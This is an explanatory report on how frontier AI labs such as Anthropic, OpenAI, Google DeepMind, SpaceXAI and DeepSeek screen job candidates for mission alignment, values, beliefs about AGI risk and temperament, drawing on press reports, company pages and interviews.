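# Mission screening in frontier AI lab hiring and the shared beliefs of lab staff

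## What is mission screening?

Mission screening means judging job candidates partly on whether they agree with an organisation's purpose or are committed to it. Charities, churches and political campaigns routinely hire this way, as do some frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The labs' stated purposes usually concern very powerful AI, and often artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though companies define it differently. The main labs in this report are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

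A values interview is a hiring round about a candidate's ethics, motives and outlook, and is one of the places where mission screening happens. Culture fit is an interviewer's judgement that a candidate resembles or suits the people already there. A candidate can fit in well without caring about the organisation's purpose at all. Psychologists use the term person–organisation fit for the measured match between a person's values and an organisation's.

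### Four things under one name

When a lab says that it wants "mission alignment", it may be testing beliefs about AI, moral commitment, temperament or loyalty to the company.

The clearest test of belief comes from a single team, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on severe risks from future systems. Google DeepMind's *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (2026) lists mission alignment first among the qualities the team wants in applicants. Team members "are bought into the idea that AGI might come soon", think that it could threaten humanity's existence, and feel a responsibility to do something about it. They share these premises but disagree a good deal about the details and the best plan. The company's general invitation to applicants, in Google DeepMind's *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, is much broader. It is addressed to "people who share our drive" to build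 AI safely and responsibly, a description that almost anyone would accept.

Moral commitment means that a candidate would put the mission before pay, rank or an easier life. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* lists "Put the mission first" as one of seven values and calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". Anthropic also subsidises employees' giving by matching their donations of equity one for one, up to 25% of their grant.

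Temperament covers how a person behaves among colleagues. Anthropic calls itself a "high-trust, low-ego organization", and Basu reported that the company wrote in its stock-market filing about teams where the best argument wins regardless of the speaker's rank. Recruiters at OpenAI value something similar. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, its head of recruiting, recalled in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025) that his interviewers had liked his humility, shown by his willingness to take a job several levels below others he could have had.

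Unlike the other criteria, loyalty to the company does not appear on the hiring pages of OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceXAI. Interviewers can still screen for it if they treat doubts about the company as doubts about its purpose.

A candidate can meet some of these criteria and fail others, as an invented example shows. Lena is a security engineer who expects AGI within five years and thinks it could go catastrophically wrong, so she passes on belief. She has three job offers and says openly that she will take the one that pays best, so she fails on moral commitment. She does well on temperament, because former colleagues report that she shares credit and changes her mind when she is wrong. When an interviewer asks what she would do if the company released a model she considered unsafe, she says she would object and, if that failed, resign and go to a regulator. That answer fails her on loyalty.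 If Lena were instead willing to work for half the pay, but thought AGI was fifty years away and the talk of extinction overblown, she would pass on moral commitment and fail on belief. An interviewer who wrote "not mission-aligned" in her file could mean either version of her.

Some of these qualities also conflict. A person who cares deeply about the purpose has more reason to leave, or to make trouble, when the company strays from it. This conflict came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about catastrophic AI risk, when an OpenAI employee posting as leopold advertised jobs on the company's new Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. He hoped that the team would hire people who "really get AGI risk". One reader asked whether senior management would listen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its AGI research. Nobody answered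 in the thread, which annoyed the reader. The question is a fair one for any lab that screens for belief in the danger, because that belief is also a reason to oppose the lab's work.

### What the stated missions would have a recruiter look for

The four companies' mission statements differ in how much a candidate must already believe for them to make sense. What follows is an inference from their wording, and a recruiter may never think about the mission statement.

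Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution Overview* gives the company's mission as "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". This presupposes that a transition is coming and that it could go badly. Anthropic also describes its existence as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. A recruiter who took this seriously would want someone who fears the technology but is willing to build it. Many people share the fear but reject the bet, and they would be poor matches despite agreeing with Anthropic about nearly everything else.

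OpenAI's 2018 Charter states the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Someone hiring on that basis would look for people who think such systems are possible and care who benefits from them. It is less clear how safety fits into the mission, because OpenAI has changed its wording. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced the statement through the company's tax filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut it to one sentence that did not mention safety. Gioino (2026) connected this removal with OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company and reported concern that safety would now be a lower priority. Euronews (2026) compared the Charter with the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 and found less emphasis on AGI.

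OpenAI has not updated its hiring text to match. Its *Interview guide* still describes a workforce with one thing in common, dedication to building "safe artificial intelligence that benefits all of humanity", and recommends the Charter as preparation. A candidate in 2026 who follows this advice will study an older statement of the company's purpose than the one it now uses.

Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives the company's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". This contains no claim about when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it is. A recruiter could look for conscientiousness and an interest in useful science, and would turn away few people for their beliefs. The safety team's advert is far more demanding than the company's mission.

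SpaceXAI's *Build AI that advances humanity* gives the company's mission as "to understand the universe". A job advert, SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), expands this into building AI that can accurately understand the universe and help people in their pursuit of knowledge, then lists curiosity, work ethic and initiative. These criteria test temperament and drive, so someone who thinks the whole debate about AI risk is a waste of time could meet them.

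### Why labs screen at all

One reason for a lab to screen for mission, as well as hiring the best engineers and paying them well, is that research effort is hard to monitor. A researcher who spends two months on an idea that fails can look much like one who spent two months coasting. An employer who cannot tell the two apart has reason to prefer people who would work hard unwatched. Candela gave this reason in his own terms in OpenAI's talk: "culture is what people do when you're not looking." He added that only culture holds together a large team of people who act on their own initiative.

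Mission screening is also meant to protect secrets. The people who train a model have to know how it works, and they can remember much of what they know. The company can log who opens which file, but it has to trust engineers not to share what they remember with friends at rival firms.

The remaining reason is that staff will face decisions nobody can foresee. No employment contract can specify what an engineer should do if, two years from now, a safety test on a new kind of model gives an ambiguous result a week before launch. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and shared purpose is one way to fill them. Candela made roughly this point when he said that there is "no blueprint" for building or deploying the technology. Google DeepMind's safety team makes a related claim about speed, that people who share a mission can coordinate in ways that other teams find difficult.

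These reasons do not all support the same test, which the labs rarely acknowledge. The monitoring problem is a reason to hire committed people, or perhaps just conscientious ones. The secrecy problem is a reason to hire people who are discreet and somewhat loyal. Believing that AGI is near does not make a person either, and someone who puts the mission before the company might even leak for the mission's sake. Only the problem of unforeseen decisions gives a lab much reason to care what its staff believe about AI, because people who expect different futures will decide differently in situations the lab did not foresee.

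Talk about mission is also partly advertising. Candela was addressing more than 11,000 potential applicants, and he named the mission first among the things that attract people to OpenAI. Such talk may also be partly a convenient way to turn applicants down, since he says every job posting brings so many applications that his team struggles to answer them.

### Missionaries and mercenaries

Much of the argument about motives in AI hiring borrows a contrast between missionaries and mercenaries from venture capital. John Doerr, an investor at Kleiner Perkins, described it at a Wharton conference in San Francisco on 31 March, apparently in 2000. According to Knowledge at Wharton's report of the speech, he said that missionaries lead the truly great ventures. He said mercenaries are driven by paranoia, think opportunistically and sprint, while missionaries are driven by passion, think strategically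 and settle in for a marathon. He repeated the contrast at Stanford in Stanford eCorner's *Mercenaries and Missionaries* (2005).

Doerr was talking about founders and the companies they lead, not proposing a test for job applicants. In his account, missionaries recognise the importance of money but mainly want to make meaning.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applied the contrast to employees in the summer of 2025, after Meta had hired at least nine people from OpenAI for its new superintelligence division. He told staff that he was proud of how mission-oriented the industry was, that there would always be some mercenaries, and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" (Jackson, 2025, *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful,' Says OpenAI Remains Mission-Driven*, relaying a report by WIRED). He also predicted that Meta's approach would lead to "very deep cultural problems"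 (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive*).

In the same message Altman told staff that OpenAI stock had much more upside than Meta's and that the company was reviewing pay. Gizmodo read this as a quiet admission that the mission might no longer be enough to keep people. Jackson remarked dryly that cash counts as mercenary when Meta offers it and as mission when OpenAI does. Doerr's version is compatible with a pay rise. Altman's is harder to reconcile with one, because he used the words to sort people by which offer they accepted, and an employee may leave for money, for a better project or out of dislike for the boss.

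### Where beliefs can count in the hiring process

Hiring at the labs broadly follows the usual order in the technology industry: sourcing, referral, a recruiter call, skills tests, sometimes a values interview, and an offer.

Sourcing means finding people who have not applied. An advert for a research recruiter at OpenAI describes searches that run from "early talent mapping", or working out who in a field is worth approaching, to the signed offer. Candela said that AI tools can now fill out a thin professional profile from a person's activity on X, Reddit and GitHub. He said this helps people without a polished CV, and it probably does. Recruiters can also use the same posts to learn what a person thinks about AI before asking them.

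Referrals also select for shared beliefs. When leopold asked forum readers to pass the Preparedness jobs on to friends who would fit, he was recruiting from a circle that already took catastrophic risk seriously. Few sceptics hear about a job this way, so nobody needs to reject them.

Google DeepMind's safety team asks applicants for one paragraph on why they would be good at the job and another on why they want to work there. The team warns that it can learn little about mission alignment from a CV alone, so applicants without relevant experience need to explain why they want to move into the field. SpaceXAI instead asks for a "statement of exceptional work". Publishing a mission criterion also changes who applies. This is the first step in attraction–selection–attrition theory, which holds that people within an organisation grow more alike because similar people apply, get in and stay.

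OpenAI expects candidates to discuss their motivations and goals on the first call. Candela advised them to show curiosity about the mission and leave pay, level and job title for later. Candidates who haven't heard this advice therefore risk looking like mercenaries by bringing up salary first.

Skills tests leave the least room for applicants' beliefs to affect hiring, but beliefs can still matter. Google DeepMind's team allows coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, in all its engineering interviews, and expects most people who decline to use them to fail. An engineer with a low opinion of these tools is therefore at a disadvantage, even though the interviewers grade only the work.

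Labs differ most in how they interview for values. Anthropic holds a separate culture interview. OpenAI doesn't list one. Its final stage is four to six hours of interviews with four to six people, focused on the candidate's expertise. It also looks for "alignment with our mission and values", which interviewers presumably judge from conversations about other topics. Google DeepMind's safety team holds a short early interview about "a few things that matter to us". SpaceXAI lists only a screening interview and technical interviews before the offer, which goes to people with exceptional skills "and mindset", though "mindset" could mean many things.

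With the offer comes the negotiation over pay. Up to then a candidate's statement that the mission comes first has cost nothing.

### "AGI-pilled"

Some of this screening looks for people who are "AGI-pilled", which is slang in and around the labs for being convinced that AGI is near and will change almost everything. The "-pilled" ending comes from the red pill in the film *The Matrix*, which shows the hero the world as it really is, so the word can flatter believers for seeing the truth. It can also mock them, as in the section heading "How Silicon Valley got AGI-pilled" in *Are you feeling it?*, an article that likens the idea of AGI to a conspiracy theory.

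The hiring texts use more respectable phrases for the same thing. The Google DeepMind safety team wrote "bought into" in July 2026. The "really get" in leopold's post is closer to the slang, because it implies that the belief is a form of understanding and that a person who disagrees has not understood yet. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* (April 2025) reported a weaker case, an advert for a job studying how AGI would affect economics, law, health and education. The job's premise is that AGI arrives, but a scholar can study a hypothetical without being convinced of it.

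The term "AGI-pilled" doesn't indicate whether a person finds the prospect of AGI frightening or what they would give up for it. An AGI-pilled engineer may want to slow the technology down or build it as fast as possible. If Altman was right about the upside in OpenAI's stock, such an engineer also has a strong financial reason to join the company.

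## What do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask candidates about values?

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic screens candidates' values more elaborately than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does. Its founders talk openly about their culture interview, though Anthropic doesn't mention it under "How we hire" on its careers page. Candidates and former employees, nearly all anonymous, have revealed most of the known questions. OpenAI publishes its criteria and has its recruiters explain them. Google DeepMind has said less, mostly through one team.

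### Anthropic's first stages

*How to Get a Job at Anthropic in 2027*, a post on the recruiting blog The Undercover Recruiter last updated in November 2026, outlines Anthropic's whole hiring process. It lists a written application, a recruiter call, a skills assessment, a call with the hiring manager and then several online interviews, one of them about values. The process ends with reference checks and team matching. The post warns that Anthropic often changes its hiring rules.

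Anthropic first asks about motives on the application form. *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants* (Burleigh, May 2025) described an open question, "Why Anthropic?", which applicants had to answer in 200 to 400 words. They also had to respond to a policy that forbade using AI in their applications. A spokesperson told Burleigh that the company was looking for "signals on what candidates value" and their own reasons for wanting to work there.

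Anthropic had dropped that ban by 10 July 2025. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks applicants to write a first draft themselves and then invites them to polish it with Claude, the company's AI model. Candidates may not use AI in live interviews unless Anthropic says otherwise. The guidance also suggests that they ask Claude what Anthropic values in applicants. Anthropic uses Claude to develop interview questions, though not to make hiring decisions. Candidates can therefore rehearse with the model that helped to prepare the interview, which is unlikely to make their answers more revealing.

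Little is publicly known about the recruiter call. Anthropic tells candidates for technical jobs that interviewers will ask what motivates them, and it wants people in non-technical jobs to have "a genuine interest in the mission". Recruiters presumably raise both subjects early.

### The culture interview

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, says the company has had a culture interview "since day one". She previously led recruiting at OpenAI and at Stripe, a payments company. In Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), she advised other founders to write down their values, describe what each looks like in practice, and assess candidates for them as objectively as possible. Otherwise, she warned, interviewers judging culture fit rely on "vibes" and hire people who resemble themselves.

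In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic* (January 2026), Amodei named three things Anthropic looks for in the job interview. The first is mission alignment, which she explained as coming to Anthropic because of its public benefit mission. The second is integrity, meaning that a candidate has made difficult decisions to stand up for their values. The third is collaboration. She said there are others, but she did not want to give all the topics away.

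Axios' *Scoop*, which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that an employee nominated for the task conducts the interview. *Mission as Management*, a blog post by Meyer, adds that interviewers need at least 30 days at the company and training in several stages. If that unconfirmed claim is right, an interviewer who joined last month could be judging applicants' fit with a culture while still learning it.

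A former employee told Axios that Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script the conversation. Interviewers can therefore ask something else when a candidate recites a prepared answer. However, two candidates may face rather different interviews, which fits less well with Daniela Amodei's advice about objectivity.

Bloomberg Businessweek published a feature on Anthropic's hiring process on 28 May 2026, and its reporter discussed the process in a Bloomberg television interview. The reporter said that much of it is standard but the culture interview is unusual. Many companies use this kind of interview as a quick check that the candidate isn't odd. According to the reporter, Anthropic wants people who are odd in many ways, think differently and push back, but who also fit the culture it has closely defined. Candidates used to describing a work project and how it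 went had to explain past decisions and how they felt about them. The programme's presenter said that some had likened the experience to therapy.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, a written summary of the same feature, reports up to five rounds of interviews and tests. In the culture interview, candidates answer questions about their values, worldview and ethical dilemmas. Anthropic also expects them to think critically about the company. If so, the interview tests more than loyalty, and a candidate who can name something Anthropic got wrong may do better than one who admires everything. It is harder to know how much criticism an interviewer will tolerate.

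The Decoder reports that failing the culture interview leaves a candidate with almost no chance of being hired, which suggests that the interview works as an informal veto. It is unclear who makes the final decision. Anthropic gives no feedback on interviews, and it asks rejected candidates to wait 12 months before reapplying unless their experience or skills have materially changed. Without feedback, an engineer who failed on values could easily assume the problem was technical and spend that year practising coding.

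### The stock question and the moral quandary

The best-known question is about losing money for the sake of safety. One applicant told Axios that an interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. Interviewers may put the question in their own words, which would explain the difference.

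One person posting on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, described an interview answer that failed. They had told the interviewer that they would not be happy, and that they wanted to do good while building a self-sustaining business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The post is weak evidence, because nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the interview took place, and candidates often misread their interviewers.

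It isn't obvious what a good answer would be. Lena, the invented security engineer from the previous section, thinks that AI could go catastrophically wrong but takes whichever job pays best. She might say that she would be miserable about the money but that the company would have done the right thing. An interviewer could mark her down for being miserable or up for recognising that the company was right. Another candidate might say cheerfully that he wouldn't mind, because he had never expected the shares to be worth much. The question would be harder for someone who already had a fortune in Anthropic stock, but most candidates have none.

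The scenario is extreme, but Axios compared it with two decisions Anthropic has made. The company lost government contracts by refusing to give the US military unfettered use of its technology, and it limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. But the Claude app reached first place in the US app-store charts after the dispute with the military, and Axios pointed out that it is hard to tell whether either decision reduced revenue overall.

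Anthropic seems to have added the question fairly recently. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, and posts on Blind indicate that Anthropic was asking it in 2025. The former employees said only that the question was new, but Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic* reports that they "dispute the inclusion of this question", which suggests they denied that Anthropic asks it. Their account is compatible with Daniela Amodei's, since Anthropic could have held the interview from the first day and added the question years later. The change would fit a worry that Axios attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, about whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

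Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. This question closely matches the integrity criterion and is arguably better than the one about stock, because it concerns a real event that the interviewer can ask about in detail. But some candidates have had more occasion than others to face such a quandary. A nurse may have faced several by the age of thirty, while a mathematician who went straight from a doctorate to a well-paid research job may never have had to risk anything for a principle, which is little evidence of what she would do if she had to.

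### Does Anthropic test beliefs about AI risk?

Daniela Amodei's account suggests Anthropic does not look for particular moral beliefs. She said candidates should have stood up for their values, "whatever those are". Taken literally, this means a pacifist who left a weapons company and an officer who resigned over defence cuts could both pass.

Dario Amodei said something similar about AI in a 2024 interview with Time, quoted in Futurism's *The CEO of Anthropic Has a Framed Picture of a Giant Robot*. He said Anthropic is not a company that believes "a certain set of things" about the dangers of AI, because how dangerous AI will be is an empirical question. He described a staff with many perspectives and a shared commitment to "the public purpose". A more recent description of a good hire also leaves out AI risk. *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*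 (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, likes generalists, people with low egos, and "empiricists" who will drop a brilliant idea when a customer shows them that it is wrong.

Other evidence suggests that a candidate's view of AI risk does come up. The Undercover Recruiter tells applicants for every kind of job to prepare for questions about AI safety. In its guidance on Claude, Anthropic offers a sample prompt for a study guide that includes "AI safety concepts". Daniela Amodei explained one of the company's published values, "Hold light and shade", as recognising that AI carries both great risk and great opportunity. A candidate who saw only one of the two would have trouble sharing that value.

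The stock question involves beliefs less directly. It presupposes that a safety reason could be good enough for Anthropic to give up its AI ambitions. A candidate who thinks warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated can accept this for the sake of argument, but would probably find it harder to sound sincere than a candidate who is very worried about catastrophe.

The two sets of evidence are compatible. Anthropic may not mark candidates on their beliefs about AI, but may still ask questions that are easier to answer for people who are worried about it. The most informative case would be a sceptic who knows the arguments for catastrophic risk and thinks they fail. An interviewer could see that person's answers as independent thought or as a failure to take the mission seriously. None of the public accounts describes how such a candidate fared.

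### Whom Anthropic turns down

Dario Amodei described the kinds of candidates Anthropic rejects in a conversation with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, on 13 November 2026. According to Gomez's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*, he said that every hire goes through a culture interview and that the company has turned down technically gifted people who did not fit. He said it does not want jerks, or people who try to steal the show and work badly with others, or people "who aren't oriented towards the public benefit". He estimated that he spends 40 to 50 percent of his time on talent and culture.

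Press reports simplified these remarks. Hindustan Times, drawing on a report by Business Insider, presented them as "four types of people" whom Anthropic avoids. Amodei did not use that grouping, and its first three types (the unpleasant, the attention-seeking and the uncooperative) could describe the same person. The Indian Express' *Don’t apply to Anthropic if you’re only ‘technically talented’* quoted him more fully, but then said that technically talented people do not fit the company's culture, when his point was that talent doesn't make up for failing the other criteria. In that quotation he called the company "very disciplined" about turning such people down, and said that this is painful in the short run but produces a team in which "everyone is on the same side".

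Most of this concerns temperament. Only the remark about public benefit concerns purpose, and it doesn't require a view on when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. The phrase about being on the same side is more ambiguous, because it could describe people who want the same outcome but argue about how to reach it, or people who no longer argue.

Amodei also had a commercial reason to say that Anthropic rejects gifted people over values. JPMorgan Chase was one of the lead underwriters of the company's stock-market listing, which was days away, and investors like to hear that a company can be selective in hiring. His claim is plausible, and it agrees with what The Decoder reported months earlier about the consequences of failing. But without a count of these rejections, outsiders can't tell how often they happen.

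### OpenAI

OpenAI has no separate values interview, so it has to ask about motives in other conversations. Besides alignment with the mission, its interview guide lists collaboration, effective communication and openness to feedback, which almost any employer would want.

Two OpenAI recruiting staff were more specific in *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded talk for potential applicants. Red Avila, a recruiter with more than five years at the company, said what matters is whether people understand the mission, feel connected to it and believe in it. He thought this would motivate them more than a big title would, and that nobody can fake genuine passion. Sarah Warkov, who finds candidates and holds early calls with them, said OpenAI wants people "to be concerned about the safety of what we're building" and called safety a huge part of what recruiters look for. Her description comes closer to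 a required belief about risk than anything in the interview guide.

The sample questions are much less demanding than the requirement. Warkov usually asks what interested a candidate in OpenAI and how AI affects their life today. She also asks about a time they had to learn something new quickly and about their biggest technical challenge. She cares more about how they approached the challenge than about the problem itself. None of these questions mentions safety, so a candidate who is concerned about it may have to bring it up.

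Avila often meets candidates after their first interviews. He asks what success would feel like if they joined, then asks them to imagine that six months have passed and the job isn't working out, and to say why. This makes it easier for candidates to voice doubts about the company. They might cite the hours or the manager, or they might say that OpenAI had released a model too early.

OpenAI's recruiters talk most about drive. In his talk for OpenAI, Candela, the head of recruiting, described the people the company wants as "doers who do things". He listed ownership of a problem from start to finish, willingness to build from nothing, curiosity, motivation, a record of excellent work, low ego and readiness to help colleagues. Avila was blunter about managers, saying OpenAI has little room for "kings, queens, royalty, or armchair philosophers". An applicant who did well in Anthropic's introspective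 interview might need to switch to talking about what they had shipped when interviewing at OpenAI.

Candela did give a reason to care about more than drive. He recalled a conference where someone asked the cellist Yo-Yo Ma what it would take for him to trust an AI. Ma answered that he would need to know who had built it, and what their intentions and values were. On that view, the trustworthiness of the technology depends partly on the character of the staff. Yet most of the qualities on Candela's list, such as energy, modesty and helpfulness, could belong to someone with bad intentions. The question about motivation is the main exception, but candidates can easily prepare for it. Candela advised them to work out beforehand how their past work relates to the mission.

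OpenAI also sends mixed signals about how similar it wants its staff to be. In its guide, it asks for "diverse perspectives and backgrounds", whereas Candela said that people want to work with "like-minded people". He meant people who will jump into the unknown while afraid, which is a shared temperament more than shared opinions. The recruiters also welcomed unusual careers, such as that of a professional poker player who had joined a research programme.

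It is unclear who makes the final hiring decision. Warkov said that people in her job hold the first call and then advise the hiring team on how to proceed, while recruiters manage the final interviews and the offer. Candela said that humans, not AI, make the decisions, and that he insists on interviewers giving complete feedback within a couple of hours. Neither the guide nor the two talks explain whether a candidate who is strong in everything else can fail on the mission alone, though by most accounts such a candidate can at Anthropic.

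### Google DeepMind

The clearest demand for a belief at any of the three labs is still in the July 2026 advert for Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, which requires applicants to take seriously the possibility that AGI is near and dangerous. Applicants for other Google DeepMind jobs, such as chemist or product engineer, have no reason to expect the same demand.

For the rest of Google DeepMind, the most likely values screen is for "Googleyness", Google's long-standing hiring term for the personal qualities it wants. People usually take it to include humility, conscientiousness and comfort with ambiguity, so it tests temperament and has little to do with AGI. Because Google DeepMind is part of Google, its interviewers may well look for these qualities, but it is unclear whether they rate them formally or whether a low rating could lead them to reject a strong researcher. There is no good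 evidence that Google DeepMind gives every candidate a values interview like Anthropic's.

The table lists the stages at which each lab appears to consider values.

| Lab | Stage | What it tests | Who decides | Quality of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Written "Why Anthropic?" answer | Motives, interest in the company, writing | Unclear | Good: a spokesperson quoted by Burleigh, and the company's own guidance |
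| Anthropic | Recruiter call | Probably motives and experience | Unclear | Weak: a recruiting blog for the stage, inference for the content |
| Anthropic | Culture interview | Mission alignment, integrity, collaboration | A nominated employee conducts it; failing nearly always ends the application | Good for the criteria, from the founders; moderate for the questions, from anonymous sources in Axios; second-hand for the effect of failing, from The Decoder |
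| OpenAI | First calls | Motivation, goals, interest in the mission, concern about safety | Recruiting staff advise the hiring team | Good: the company's guide and named recruiters, though all of it is promotional |
| OpenAI | Final interviews | Mainly expertise, communication and collaboration | Unclear | Good for the format, from the company's guide; silent on how much the mission counts |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety team | Written paragraph and short early interview | Belief that AGI may be near and dangerous, and a sense of responsibility | Unclear | Good, but for one team only: its own advert |
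| Google DeepMind, other teams | Unknown | Possibly "Googleyness" | Unclear | Poor: inference from Google's general practice |

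## How do speed-first and non-Western labs choose staff?

SpaceXAI's published hiring process includes no interview about values, and Meta built much of its superintelligence group by approaching people directly. Who joins labs like these still depends on more than talent, because people also choose or avoid a lab for its working hours, national purpose, commitment to open-source software or founder. The best-documented case is the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose founder says he recruits people who share the company's values and has never written those values down.

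### SpaceXAI and exceptional work

SpaceXAI was still called xAI when it published the fullest descriptions of its hiring. According to xAI's *Careers*, members of the technical staff evaluate applications, and the company generally does not use recruiters to assess candidates. The most important part of the application is the "statement of exceptional work". xAI's *Exceptional Software Engineer (London)*, an advert live in May 2026, tells applicants that their previous industry is irrelevant and that someone who built computer systems for spacecraft could do well. The 15-minute first call is technical, and the company matches the candidate to a team only when it makes the offer.

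The advert's three examples of exceptional achievement are fixing a critical problem "under impossible deadlines", turning round a failing project or company, and doing something widely thought unfeasible. All three involve succeeding against the odds, and a researcher who spent six years patiently improving a measurement would struggle to describe her career that way. Lena, the invented security engineer from earlier sections, could describe a break-in she contained over a weekend, and the interviewers might never ask what she thinks about AI. If her proudest moment was persuading an employer not to release an unsafe product, she would have to guess whether that counts as exceptional.

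The test seems to come from Elon Musk's way of running companies more than from anything particular to AI. Fortune (2024) reported that X, his social network, asked applicants the same question about exceptional work and valued "shipping code rather than talking about road maps". The London advert likewise describes a flat organisation where everyone does hands-on work and leadership goes to people who show initiative and consistently deliver.

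On its careers page, xAI asks for "a strong sense of urgency" and claims that staff "work hard but avoid burnout", but gives no hours. Musk was blunter in a November 2022 email to the staff of Twitter, now X. He told them that they would need to be "extremely hardcore" and work long hours at high intensity, and that anyone who did not accept by the next day would leave with severance pay. The email is old and concerned a different company, which xAI later bought. But it sorted staff by their willingness to work long hours for Musk, and someone who remembers it may decide not to apply to xAI.

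Several of the people who founded xAI with Musk in 2023 have left, including Igor Babuschkin and Kyle Kosic. Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024, and Babuschkin announced in August 2025 that he would start an investment firm to support AI safety research. These departures are weak evidence about hiring, because founders do not go through the process they set up for everyone else, but they suggest that outstanding technical ability and an early stake in the company were not enough to keep people there.

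### Direct approaches at Meta, good character at Safe Superintelligence

Meta's superintelligence group recruited its first members largely by reputation. eWeek described an internal memo that named Alexandr Wang, founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI; Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; and 11 engineers from labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People recruited this way usually have not written a paragraph about why they want the job. The recruiter already knows their papers, the models they worked on and what former colleagues think of them.

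A side effect is that Meta hires people whom other labs have already screened. An engineer hired from Anthropic has presumably passed the culture interview there, including any questions about integrity and giving up money for safety. But the people who took their lab's mission most seriously are probably more likely to refuse Meta's offers, so Meta would tend to get those who cared less about it or thought they could pursue it better elsewhere. The size of the offers complicates this further, which a later section covers.

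Business Day (2024) reported in September that Daniel Gross, then chief executive of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), said the company spent hours vetting whether candidates had "good character". He wanted extraordinary ability and did not want to put too much weight on credentials and experience. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had founded SSI with Gross and Daniel Levy that June. The founders described SSI as "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap" (Hetzner, 2024).

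Gross's account does not define good character or describe how SSI checks for it. Hours of conversation may show whether a candidate is kind or evasive, but they may mainly show whether the founders enjoy the candidate's company. Daniela Amodei warned about this kind of judgement when she criticised interviewers who rely on "vibes". The account also dates from the company's first months, so SSI may hire differently now.

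By July 2025 Gross had gone to Meta to lead its AI products division, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Sutskever to lead Safe Superintelligence after Meta poaches CEO Gross* (2025). A syndicated version of the story by Hu adds, also from unnamed sources, that Meta had tried to recruit Sutskever and buy Safe Superintelligence. eWeek, citing CNBC's sources, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approached Gross after Sutskever refused.

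Gross's departure shows that a lab can select honest and decent people without selecting people who will stay, which was not among SSI's stated criteria. It does not prove that the vetting failed, because changing jobs is no sign of bad character and Gross was the one doing the vetting.

### DeepSeek's early preference for the young and curious

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng founded both. Most claims about whom he hires come from two long interviews from 2023 and 2024, when DeepSeek was small, so they are better evidence of its early hiring than of its current hiring.

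In the earlier interview, published by Yu as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said that High-Flyer recruits for ability and that new graduates and people one or two years out of university filled most of its core technical jobs. He argued that experienced people will tell you without thinking how to do something, while inexperienced people have to work it out and may find an answer that suits present conditions better. His example was High-Flyer's two main salespeople, one of whom had worked in the machinery trade and the other had written software for a brokerage. He admitted that hiring this way takes patience, since the two got nothing done in the first year.

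When Yu asked what was essential in a DeepSeek recruit, Liang named passion and solid basic skills. He thought passion was easy to recognise, because people who have it often come looking for you. In the 2024 interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that the hiring standard "has always been passion and curiosity" and that his staff often cared more about doing research than making money. He said that everyone who built DeepSeek's V2 model was local and that nobody had returned from overseas. They were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students near the end of their degrees and people a few years into work. DeepSeek cared little about experience, though it apparently cared a good deal about where people had studied.

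Chinese press accounts presented the preference for youth as a rule. Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported that DeepSeek, by unwritten practice, rejected anyone with more than eight years' experience and took people with more than five only if they were exceptional. The magazine gave no source. The claim also fits poorly with Liang's statement to Yu that High-Flyer did not deliberately avoid experienced people.

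Yu asked how Liang kept people working in the right direction without managing them closely. Liang answered that the company recruits "to make sure they have the same values", after which its culture keeps everyone in step. The company had not written its culture down, because he thought doing so would get in the way of innovation, and staff learned it from how managers made decisions. This values screen may be demanding, because candidates cannot rehearse for an unpublished standard or tell whether they failed it or the interviewer just did not take to them.

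In a volunteer's English translation of this interview, Liang says that the company has no performance targets and no "missions". He was discussing how managers assess staff, so he almost certainly meant that they do not assign tasks, rather than that High-Flyer has no mission.

### Checking the story against the authors' careers

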